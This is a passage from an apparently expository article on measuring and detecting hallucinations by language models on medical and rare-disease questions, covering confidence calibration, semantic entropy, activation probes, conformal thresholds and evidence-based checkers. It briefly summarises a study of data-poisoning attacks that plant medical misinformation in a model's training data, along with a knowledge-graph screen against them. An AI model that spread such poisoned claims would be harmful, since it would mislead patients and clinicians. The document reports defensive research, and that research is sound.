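| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80, in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high but varied more. With the best token-probability cut-off for GPT-4o, 98% of the answers above it were right, compared with 66% of those below. That cut-off rounds to 100%, so even an answer with a probability of 99% was flagged as a possible error. The cut-off still missed 13% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and flagged about a fifth of its right ones.

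Uncertainty is unusually easy to measure when the answer is an exam letter, because a single token holds the whole answer. In free text, a model can write "HGD", "the HGD gene" or "homogentisate 1,2-dioxygenase", so its probability is split among these wordings even if all of it goes to the same gene. If a company doesn't release its model's probabilities, a developer can run the answer through a second, open model and use that model's probabilities instead. As *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this measures the second model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from the first model's.

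Newer models' stated confidence is better calibrated, at least on exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 100 questions from each of 20 specialties, then had each model rate its confidence in its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average ECE of 0.060 and GPT-5 had 0.063, about half GPT-4o's 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude (90.4% against 88.6%) but worse calibrated, at 0.094. Averaged across models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Chance probably accounts for some of that range, because each specialty had only 100 questions divided among several bins. The paper gives no AUROC, so it does not show how well the confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones.

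Stated confidence is much less reliable on some tasks closer to patient care. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models explained scan reports to patients and rated their own certainty. The ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy (correlation of at most 0.124), and models made 88.4% of the most serious errors with high confidence. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could recognise from hospital notes that a diagnosis was uncertain. The best off-the-shelf model scored 0.057 out of 1. Fine-tuning raised scores to between 0.59 and 0.66, so the low scores reflect the models' training more than a fixed limit on what they can do.

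### Ten answers about one gene

Asking the same question repeatedly gets around a model's habit of stating high confidence. The simplest version, agreement, is the share of answers that match the most common one. Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers, and compares their meaning instead of their wording. It comes from a group at Oxford, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe it in three steps:

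1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens for the answers to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Work out the share *p* of answers in each group, and compute

$$H = -\sum p \ln p$$

The original version weights the answers by their token probabilities. The simpler version, which performed about as well, only counts the answers, so it works on any chatbot.

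Suppose that someone asks ten times which gene causes alkaptonuria. Six answers name FAH, three name HGD, and one names TAT, the gene for another disorder of tyrosine breakdown. Then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Agreement in this example is 60% and would stay the same if the other four answers named four different genes, but the entropy would rise to 1.23 nats. The most common answer in this example is wrong, and the entropy correctly indicates that it is doubtful.

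If all ten answers name the same gene, whether FAH or HGD, there is one group with *p* = 1 and the entropy is zero. Semantic entropy therefore cannot distinguish consistently correct answers from the same mistake repeated every time.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one medical example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one question set from the life sciences, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording alone. The models tested were open models from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

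The grouping step can raise false alarms. In one example, the second model put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so the first model's answers looked uncertain although they did not conflict. Diseases with several names seem likely to cause the same problem. If the second model has not learned that Wegener's granulomatosis and granulomatosis with polyangiitis are one disease, it will count the two names as different answers.

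A longer reply takes more work to check because it makes many claims. Farquhar and colleagues had software split GPT-4's short biographies of 21 little-documented people into 150 claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and put each question to GPT-4 three more times. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was true. A chatbot's summary of an obscure disease is a similar text, but running the procedure on every paragraph would be slow and expensive.

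Researchers have found ways to estimate the entropy with less computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate to match the usual performance with 41% fewer answers on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts the entropy from the model's internal activations instead of repeated answers, though methods that use ten times as much computation still performed better.

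Semantic entropy also performed best overall in the broadest medical comparison, though its performance varied across specialties. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 specialties. The questions had lettered options, so grouping the answers by meaning was trivial. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had the highest AUROC for semantic entropy but some of the worst calibration. Five of the specialties were chosen because they appear less often in such tests. In one of them, speech and language pathology, every model scored little better than guessing. These five are less common professions, so the results provide little evidence about rare diseases.

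There is less evidence for commercial models. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on general trivia, semantic entropy was noticeably better than GPT-5.2's stated confidence for choosing which answers to keep.

Repeated answers can also differ because the question is unclear. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), all 16 uncertainty measures tested on Llama 3.1 8B got worse when some questions were ambiguous, and the best AUROC fell from 0.872 to 0.834. A patient who asks about "the gene for tyrosinaemia" without giving the type could get three different answers, each correct for one type.

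### Reading the activations

A probe looks for signs of error in a model's internal activations. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions, record the activations in one layer as the model begins to answer, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then fit a simple classifier that gives each activation a weight and converts the weighted total into a probability of error. Checking a new answer with the fitted classifier takes very little computation.

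*Readable but Not Controllable* tested probes on four small models, using about 21,000 medical questions from four collections. The probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.76 for token probability.

Some of that success comes from mixing the collections. Meditron 7B, a medical model, got 74% of one set of exam questions wrong but only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. A probe can therefore do well by recognising which collection a question came from. Based on the paper's counts, a detector that used only the collection would score about 0.77 for Meditron, and the actual probe scored 0.80. Separate probes for each of the two sets of exam questions scored only 0.61 and 0.58 for Meditron, but still scored 0.86 and 0.79 for Llama.

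But even Llama's probe fell close to chance on unfamiliar material. After training on expert-labelled questions about research papers, it scored 0.54 to 0.56 on exam questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports the same problem outside medicine, and finds that elaborate detectors have no clear advantage over simple ones. *PARALLAX* (2026) proposes comparing each probe with a detector that uses only the text, and distrusting a probe's high score if it beats that detector's by less than 0.05.

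A probe would be hard to train for rare diseases, because training requires many answers already marked correct or incorrect, and few people can mark answers about a disorder known from six families. A developer would probably have to train the probe on common diseases and hope that it works on rare ones too.

### What happens to confidence on ultra-rare diseases

No published test of semantic entropy or activation probes appears to report results by disease rarity. Jiang and colleagues did so for stated confidence and token probability. Most of their small models were right for about 40% of patients with less rare diseases, but none exceeded 4.6% for ultra-rare ones (here, those affecting fewer than ten people per million).

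Confidence did not fall to match the drop in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the calibration error of stated confidence rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones, while the AUROC of its average token probability dropped from 0.79 to 0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to get higher probabilities than right ones, so a rule that kept the most probable answers would have favoured errors. The same model's stated confidence still ranked its ultra-rare answers well, with an AUROC of 0.905, but that of two smaller models was near chance, at 0.509 and 0.571. All these figures are rough because there were so few right answers to rank.

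Good ranking could not rescue the model, for a reason that Jiang and colleagues set out in one line. If a model is right in a share *p* of all cases and answers only the share *c* in which it is most confident, then

$$\text{accuracy on answered cases} \le \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

Qwen2.5-VL-32B gives the right answer for 43 of 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases. Even if a perfect confidence score placed all 43 among the 100 most confident answers, the other 57 would be wrong, because a confidence score can only select from the answers the model gave.

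A larger model does not have this limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, without step-by-step reasoning, ranked the right ultra-rare disease first for 18.6% of patients. Among the 10% of answers in which it stated the most confidence, about 76% were right. Its stated confidence can therefore help flag errors on rare diseases, though the 76% figure resolves ties in the model's favour and would otherwise be lower. Even 76% is far too low to act on without a specialist.

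Calibration measured mostly on common questions reveals little about rare ones, because rare questions barely affect the average. For example, a model might give 90% confidence for every answer but be right on 90% of common questions and only 20% of ultra-rare ones. If one question in 100 is ultra-rare, its overall accuracy is 89.3%, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. A patient with an ultra-rare disease would still see 90% confidence on an answer with a 20% chance of being right.

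Tests outside medicine suggest that this worry is realistic. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether the products that models recommended existed in Amazon's catalogue. The share of Mistral's recommendations that existed fell from 52.1% to 28.2% as users' tastes became more obscure, while its average confidence barely changed. Badhe and colleagues describe the same pattern in their survey of long-tail knowledge. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini were both worse calibrated on rare facts than on common ones, but GPT-4o mini was better at choosing when to abstain on the rare ones. A poorly calibrated signal can therefore still be useful if rare questions are given a different threshold.

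The evidence is mixed. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test on medical images, found fairly similar performance on more common and rarer cases, though some of its groups were very small.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A developer who has a confidence score still has to decide when the model should abstain. The scoring rule that rewards answering only above a confidence target assumes that the score is accurate. Conformal prediction works even with an inaccurate score, because it tests the score on questions with known answers and chooses a threshold that achieves a specified success rate.

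One version uses repeated answers. The score of a possible answer is 1 minus the share of the samples that gave it, so popular answers score low. The developer takes *N* calibration questions, finds the score of the correct answer to each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a permitted failure rate α, the threshold is the score in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 questions and α = 0.1, that is the 900th score. For a new question, the software keeps every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. At least 90% of the resulting sets will contain the right answer, on average, if the new questions come from the same mix as the old ones.

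If the threshold turns out to be 0.75, the set includes any answer that at least a quarter of the samples gave. When the ten answers about alkaptonuria split 6, 3 and 1, the set contains FAH and HGD but not TAT. With two candidates left, the software can abstain or refer the question to a doctor. But if all ten samples are FAH, the set contains only FAH, and the software returns the wrong gene.

The 90% applies to the sets, not to the single answers that get through, which could be right less often. It is also an average over all questions. If 950 of 1,000 questions are about common diseases and their sets contain the right answer 93% of the time, the guarantee still holds when the other 50, about rare diseases, succeed only 33% of the time:

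$$0.95 \times 93\% + 0.05 \times 33\% = 90\%$$

Standard conformal prediction can meet its overall target but fall short in particular groups, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found this pattern in hospital records, where the method fell short in several clinically important groups.

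The obvious fix is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) shows how to guarantee the rate within groups that the developer defines in advance. This is harder for smaller groups. With fewer than nine calibration questions and α = 0.1, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set has to include every possible answer, which for a gene means about 20,000. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions about Alzheimer's disease, restored the promised rate for most high-risk groups but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration patients. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that a guarantee for each individual question is impossible without strong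 assumptions.

A hospital will also see patients with diseases that its calibration set never included. Jiang and colleagues simulated this with a program that matches a patient's findings to disease profiles. They set a threshold using some diseases and tested it on others, and the program exceeded its permitted error rate in 11 to 44% of trials, depending on the setting. They estimate that certifying 80% accuracy on the most confident tenth of cases would take about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases.

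Setting a threshold on a confidence score doesn't help if the score carries no information. When the study of product recommendations applied conformal abstention to stated confidence, the hallucination rate fell by 1.65 percentage points at best and by 0.02 points in the median case. On medical exam questions, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found conformal prediction generally good at identifying overconfident answers. But removing key details from a question, which would presumably make a doctor considerably less sure, changed the models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did.

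### Mistakes that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much repeated mistakes matter. They asked models science and trivia questions, took 15 random samples for each, and called an error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the model's main answer. They then tested detection methods on the two kinds of error separately. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two question sets:

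| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Activation probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to miss the second group, which Tan and colleagues defined as errors where the sampled answers agree. More random sampling would have made the answers vary for some of these errors. The trend with model size is more worrying. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many, or slightly more, that repeated. If current models follow the same trend, a growing share of their errors will be undetectable by repeating the question.

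The last row of the table adds a probe on a second model, which is given the first model's answer to read. This works because models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B consistently repeated one. When the second model was the larger Qwen2.5 72B, the best weighting ignored the first model's activations, so the method no longer measured the first model's own uncertainty. The method may also work less well on rare diseases, where both models can be trained on the same sparse literature or share a tendency to suggest FOXG1.

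In medicine, asking a model the same question repeatedly should work best for catching guesses about arbitrary details, such as the year of a first report or the title of a supporting article, because a guess tends to change between attempts. It is much less likely to catch a common fact given in place of a rare one, because the model may say FAH every time. The model could repeat the fake symptoms of bixonimania just as consistently. It might also define a made-up word like "Convulorrhea" the same way in every sample, because the word's parts suggest a meaning.

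Edge cases present a similar difficulty. Kim and colleagues designed exam questions to provoke a familiar but wrong answer. On these questions, confidence calculated from how often o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models repeated the same answer was much higher than their accuracy. A model that attributes a cough to ramipril, even though the cough began before the patient took the drug, is likely to do so in all ten samples. If every sample leaves out the same contraindication, comparing them does not reveal the omission.

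## Can answers be checked against outside evidence?

Outside evidence can expose mistakes that a model repeats consistently. If a chatbot names FAH as the gene for alkaptonuria in all ten samples, the agreement between samples gives no hint of the error, but Orphanet lists the gene as HGD. Software can look up the answer, but it has to find the right source and read it correctly, and many rare diseases have few sources.

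### Four claims about alkaptonuria

Most automated checkers split an answer into individual claims, search for evidence on each one, decide whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim, and combine the verdicts into a score. Retrieval augmentation runs a similar search before the model answers.

Suppose a chatbot gives this invented answer:

> Mutations in the FAH gene cause alkaptonuria. The disease is autosomal recessive. It affects about one person in 400,000 in Portugal. No drug has EU approval for it.

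The software first rewrites the answer as claims that make sense on their own, so "It affects" becomes "Alkaptonuria affects". It then searches for each claim, and might find the following:

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FAH mutations cause alkaptonuria | Orphanet lists HGD | Contradicted |
| Inheritance is autosomal recessive | Orphanet agrees | Supported |
| It affects one in 400,000 people in Portugal | Figures for other countries only | Not covered |
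| No drug has EU approval | An old review agrees, but a 2020 EU record shows nitisinone's approval | Contradicted |

Orphanet's entry contradicts the claim about the gene only because alkaptonuria has a single known causal gene. When several genes can cause a disease, a database entry for one of them does not rule out another. The verdict on the treatment claim depends on the dates of the sources, and a checker that found only the old review would mark that claim as supported.

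The score depends on how the software treats the prevalence claim, which the evidence doesn't cover. Only one of the four claims has support, so the answer scores 25% if the software counts the prevalence claim as false, 33% if it leaves the claim out, and 50% if it counts the claim as true. None of these scores measures how serious each error is, which needs separate grading.

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) automated every step of testing biomedical answers. GPT-4 wrote 8,573 questions from 2,519 papers in PubMed Central. After a model answered them, GPT-4o split each answer into claims, and a model connected to the web marked every claim true or false. The DAHL score is the average share of true claims per answer. GPT-4o scored 93.7%, and the open models ranged from 73.6% to 90.0%.

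Two people also scored 99 of the answers, using sources they trusted. Their scores correlated at 0.55 with the automatic ones, so the automatic scores explained only about 30% of the variation in the human scores. One difference was that the people used the surrounding sentences to interpret an unclear claim, while the software judged each claim alone.

If the software marks even one claim "unknown", DAHL drops the whole answer. If each claim about an obscure disease had a 5% chance of being marked unknown, an answer with 20 such claims would have a 64% chance of being dropped. DAHL does not report rare diseases separately, but this rule would tend to remove answers about them.

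### How many errors does a search find?

Detectors are usually scored on precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are false, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of false claims that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested a checker on answers in which clinicians had marked the false statements. The checker searched 30.3 million passages from PubMed, textbooks and a clinical reference work, then gave a language model the ten best matches for each claim. With the best search tool and GPT-5.4 as the language model, it found 25.6% of the errors in a balanced subset that five clinicians had double-checked, and 56.4% of the claims it flagged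 were errors.

Several obvious improvements did not help. Searching Google instead lowered recall to 17.4%. Letting GPT-5.4 use eight times as much reasoning did not change recall. A smaller model, Mistral Small 3, found more errors (34.9%), but its reasoning was sound in only 64% of cases, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4, so it probably found some of them by luck.

The passages were a large part of the problem. Even with the best search tool, only 14.5% of them met all the researchers' quality criteria. Many discussed the right subject but the wrong group of patients, or contained nothing for or against the claim. Others required some inference. For example, a claim might give an adult dose of ibuprofen in milligrams while the passage gives it per kilogram of body weight.

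A better search tool can lead a checker to mark more claims as supported. Switching from a widely used medical search tool to the best one cut the share of claims with no evidence from 26% to 8%. The share marked as supported rose from 65% to 78%, but the share marked as contradicted rose only from 5% to 7%. Many of the newly supported claims may have been true, but the checker still missed about three-quarters of the errors.

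Huang and colleagues' main results come from one set of 540 answers on mental health and prenatal care, which is too narrow a basis for their conclusion that these are fundamental limits of searching and then verifying. Still, finding a suitable passage should be harder for most rare diseases, which have far less literature than either of those fields.

### When the search finds nothing

A checker that finds no evidence for a claim has to treat it as false, true or undecided. When Huang and colleagues counted such claims as errors, recall rose from 25.6% to 41.9%, but precision fell from 56.4% to 46.8%.

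Failing to find evidence for a claim is a stronger warning that the claim is false when more has been written about the disease. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about a common disease, of which 100 are false, and a search finds support for 95% of the true claims and none of the false ones. That leaves 145 claims without support, of which 100 (69%) are false. For an ultra-rare disease with the same mix of true and false claims, the search might find support for only 40% of the true ones. Then 640 claims lack support, of which only 100 (16%) are false.

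When Groza and colleagues checked signs missing from Orphanet by hand, they found support elsewhere for more than two-thirds of them. Experts also leave many claims without a reference. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), only 42.9% of 5,133 claims from expert tumour guidelines had a citation.

Many genetic diseases have enough evidence to check answers against. In *Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification* (2026), the literature supported between 83.2% and 91.5% of an AI system's claims, depending on how severe the disease was. The unsupported share ranged from 5.7% to 14.1%, though some of those claims may still be true.

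*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when someone plants medical misinformation in a model's training data, and describes a way to screen the model's output. GPT-4 converts the output into triples such as "HGD, causes, alkaptonuria". Software then flags any triple it cannot match in a knowledge graph, a database of such relations. NYU Langone, where members of the team work, says the screen runs in near real time.

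The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was false. The reference standard was BIOS, a graph that an algorithm compiled from PubMed papers and abstracts. After removing synonyms, the researchers had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows how much the result depends on the graph. The researchers also tried UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies, but it contained only about 11% of the true relations they looked for. It had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. The 85.7% figure is not broken down into rare and common diseases. A graph with little information on a rare disease would flag many true claims about it.

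### References that exist but say something else

References and identifiers seem easier to check, because software can look them up directly. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* reports that 51% of the 732 references that early chatbots generated in six studies did not exist. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 references (19.9%). The rate was 6% for major depressive disorder and higher for two less familiar conditions, binge eating disorder (28%) and body dysmorphic disorder (29%), though none of the three is rare.

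A lookup has to compare the title and authors as well as test whether the identifier works. GPT-4o gave a DOI, a standard article identifier, with 33 of its fabricated references, and 21 of these DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. Software that tested only whether the link worked would have accepted those 21 references. A check on an HPO code should likewise compare the code's label with the intended sign.

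A cited article may be real and on the right subject but still not support the claim. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested a system that uses a knowledge graph to answer questions about rare neuromuscular diseases. Every PubMed ID the system cited existed, but in an audit of its claims against the cited abstracts, 46.0% of the abstracts were on the subject but did not state the claim.

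Some of those claims may appear in the full article. *Med-V1* (2026), which presents a set of small models that check claims against article abstracts, therefore labels a claim "not enough information" when the abstract is too brief to settle it. It counts a citation as wrong only if the abstract clearly fails to support the claim.

A relevant source can also be out of date. The passages that Huang and colleagues searched had no publication dates, so their checker could not favor newer ones. The risk is greater for rare diseases, where outdated pages can outnumber current ones for longer. A checker needs the date of every source, and for drug approvals it should consult the regulator's records.

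### Testing the detector or testing the model

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a collection based on research abstracts. The correct answers came from PubMedQA, and a language model wrote a false answer to each question. The researchers generally kept a false answer only if it fooled at least one of three small models, and they called it "hard" if it fooled all three.

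GPT-4o had the best F1, at 0.737 overall and 0.625 on hard items. On an evenly split test, a detector that called every answer false would score 0.667. GPT-4o's scores rose to 0.877 and 0.811 when it was also given the exact source text containing the answer, which a checker in real use would have to find first. With a "not sure" option and no source text, its F1 was 0.795, but it gave a definite verdict on only 33.9% of items.

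The name *MedHallu* is somewhat misleading, because about 76% of the false answers misinterpret the question and only 0.5% fabricate evidence. In one example, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the reply is the true but irrelevant statement that vitamin C is water-soluble and helps the immune system. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that a detector can catch a wrong gene. *Medmarks* (2026), a newer collection of medical tests, still includes *MedHallu*.

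Other tests evaluate the models that answer questions. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference, contains medical conversations and questions about case reports with planted traps, including invented diseases, non-existent guidelines and outdated treatments. Each of the 4,695 items has a marking scheme, and 60 physicians reviewed the traps and schemes. The hallucination rate, which is the share of marking criteria that a model fails, ranged from 29.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 59.0% for Qwen3 235B.

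One question asks for a tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist. The marking scheme requires the model to reject the index and also to discuss kidney function. An answer that rejects CRHI but omits kidney function therefore counts towards the hallucination rate, although it invents nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traps, such as CRHI, and the marking schemes, and DeepSeek-R1 marked the answers. Both models also took the test, finishing second and third, and the paper describes no physician review of DeepSeek-R1's marking.

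Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, tested both a detector and the models. Their work is a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. GPT-4o coordinated seven copies of OpenAI's o3, each looking for one type of error:

1. False or outdated medical facts.
2. Wrong, misrepresented or invented references.
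3. Faulty medical reasoning.
4. Ignoring, distorting or inventing details of the case.
5. Harmful recommendations.
6. Failure to follow instructions.
7. Other inaccuracies, such as confusing gender with biological sex.

The detector had an F1 of 81.5% on 260 answers, about half of them hallucinated. The hallucinated answers and the others came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart. The researchers then used the detector to assess 15 models, including o3 itself. Hallucination rates averaged 62.6% for the nine proprietary models and 72.5% for the six open ones.

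These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because all 131 prompts had already caused GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to hallucinate. They also include failures to follow instructions, which many researchers would not call hallucinations. The rates for false or outdated facts alone were 29% for proprietary models and 49% for open ones. The paper also reports an overall average of 74%, but the two group averages imply about 67%.

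None of these tests reports results for rare diseases separately:

| Source | What it tests | Reference standard | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Models' long answers | Web pages, as read by a model | 73.6–93.7% of claims true |
| Huang and colleagues | A search-based checker | Clinicians' marks on answers | 25.6% of errors found |
| Alber and colleagues | A knowledge-graph screen | The BIOS graph | F1 of 85.7% |
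| Pandit and colleagues | Models as detectors | PubMedQA answers | F1 of 73.7% for GPT-4o |
| Lu and colleagues | Models' answers to traps | Marking schemes that physicians reviewed | 29.1–59.0% of criteria failed |
| Pan and colleagues | A detector | Answers that physicians had vetted | F1 of 81.5% |
| Pan and colleagues | Models' answers to difficult prompts | The detector's verdicts | 62.6% and 72.5% hallucinated |

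### A judge that makes the same mistake

Most of these checkers rely on a language model as a judge. If the judge was trained on much the same text as the model it assesses, it may accept the same errors. For example, a judge that also associates alkaptonuria with FAH could approve the wrong gene, especially if it isn't given a source.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors tend to coincide. The correlation was substantially higher among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Tan and colleagues found less overlap when they looked only at errors that a model repeats in every sample, but they tested only a few open models on general questions. A judge from a different developer is probably safer, but its errors may not be independent of those of the model it checks.

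Using a different kind of judge may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that both are right. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) had a physician and two AI judges look for errors in medical text and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For invented terms, kappa was 0.75 between judge and physician and 0.80 between the two judges. For real terms used wrongly, it was 0.42 and 0.50. The paper takes the agreement between judges as confirmation that they detect the same errors, but shared mistakes would also raise it. FAH is a real gene in the wrong place, so it belongs with the real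 terms used wrongly, where agreement was lower.

Current model judges also differ from physicians in inconsistent ways. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, on five clinical tasks. None matched the level of agreement between physicians on all five. GPT-5 was the most generous of those three on one set of published cases but scored another set 15 points lower than physicians did, so a single adjustment for leniency would not correct both.

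*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends comparing a judge with physicians on each criterion separately. Training a judge for the task can also help. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a trained judge scored 0.826 out of 1 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.1.

Physicians are an imperfect standard, and *ClinConsensus* found substantial but uneven agreement among them. Yang and Ko, in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 health studies in which people judged models' answers. Panels usually had five or fewer members, and common weaknesses included subjective judgement and measures that differed between studies.

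Both problems are likely to be worse for ultra-rare diseases. Only a few doctors may have treated a given condition, so a panel of general specialists might reject a true but unfamiliar claim. The few experts may also have written the papers the checker searches, in which case their approval adds little independent evidence.

### What a 90% detector lets through

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of false answers, and 90% specificity, so it passes 90% of true ones. How far a reader can trust an answer that passes still depends on how many answers were false to begin with. If *f* is that share, then

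$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{f\,(1-\text{sensitivity})}{f\,(1-\text{sensitivity}) + (1-f)\,\text{specificity}}$$

For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | 5% of answers false | 40% of answers false |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged | 45 | 360 |
| False answers passed | 5 | 40 |
| True answers flagged | 95 | 60 |
| True answers passed | 855 | 540 |
| Share of passed answers that are false | 0.6% | 6.9% |
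| Share of flagged answers that are true | 68% | 14% |

If the first column describes questions about common diseases and the second questions about rare ones, an answer that passes is about 12 times as likely to be false when the disease is rare. But most warnings in the first column are false alarms, so a doctor might soon start ignoring them.

Huang and colleagues' results show the same effect. In their balanced subset, 56.4% of the checker's warnings were correct. In the full set, where errors were much less common, the checker's recall of 17.0% and F1 of 8.4% imply that only about 6% of its warnings were correct. Some of the apparent false alarms may have flagged real errors that the clinicians missed.

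False alarms also add up when a detector checks claims one at a time. If it wrongly flags 10% of true claims and its errors are independent, a fully correct answer with ten claims has a 35% chance of passing without a warning.

Researchers can use the same arithmetic to correct a measured hallucination rate for the detector's mistakes, as Pan and colleagues did:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

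In the first column of the table, the detector flags 14% of answers, and the formula recovers the true rate of 5%. The formula works only if the sensitivity and specificity are right for the answers being checked. A detector tested on common diseases may well be less sensitive on rare ones, because there is less evidence to search and its judge has less information about them. If its sensitivity fell to 60% in the second column, 160 false answers would pass instead of 40, and 23% of the answers that passed would be false.

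## What reduces these errors, and by how much?

Preventing false answers leaves fewer for a detector to miss. Developers have tried to do this by giving the model documents to read, connecting it to diagnostic software, training it further and teaching it to decline to answer. Most published results for rare diseases count correct diagnoses, but a model can diagnose more cases correctly and still invent just as many facts.

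### From a question to a passage

Retrieval augmentation needs some preparation and then works the same way for every question:

1. A developer collects documents and splits them into passages.
2. Software indexes the passages. The simplest index records which words each one contains. Another kind uses a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
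3. When a question arrives, the software picks out the passages that match it best, typically between one and ten.
4. It adds these passages to the prompt, often with an instruction to answer only from them.
5. The model writes its answer.

The weights never change, so a developer can update the system by replacing a document.

Retrieval can fail for a rare disease because no document answers the question, as with the prevalence of alkaptonuria in Portugal. The model should then abstain, but it may instead guess from what it learned in training. Retrieval can also miss a relevant document that uses a different name or spelling. Some papers spell the disease "alcaptonuria", and a simple keyword index would not match them to a question that spells it with a *k*.

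Embedding-based search handles synonyms better, but it can retrieve a passage on a similar disease. A passage on tyrosinaemia type I also mentions tyrosine, a missing enzyme and a faulty gene. If it ranked above the right passage, the model could wrongly answer FAH and cite a real source. Even a search that works perfectly can return a false document, such as the preprints about bixonimania.

### Cancer questions with and without sources

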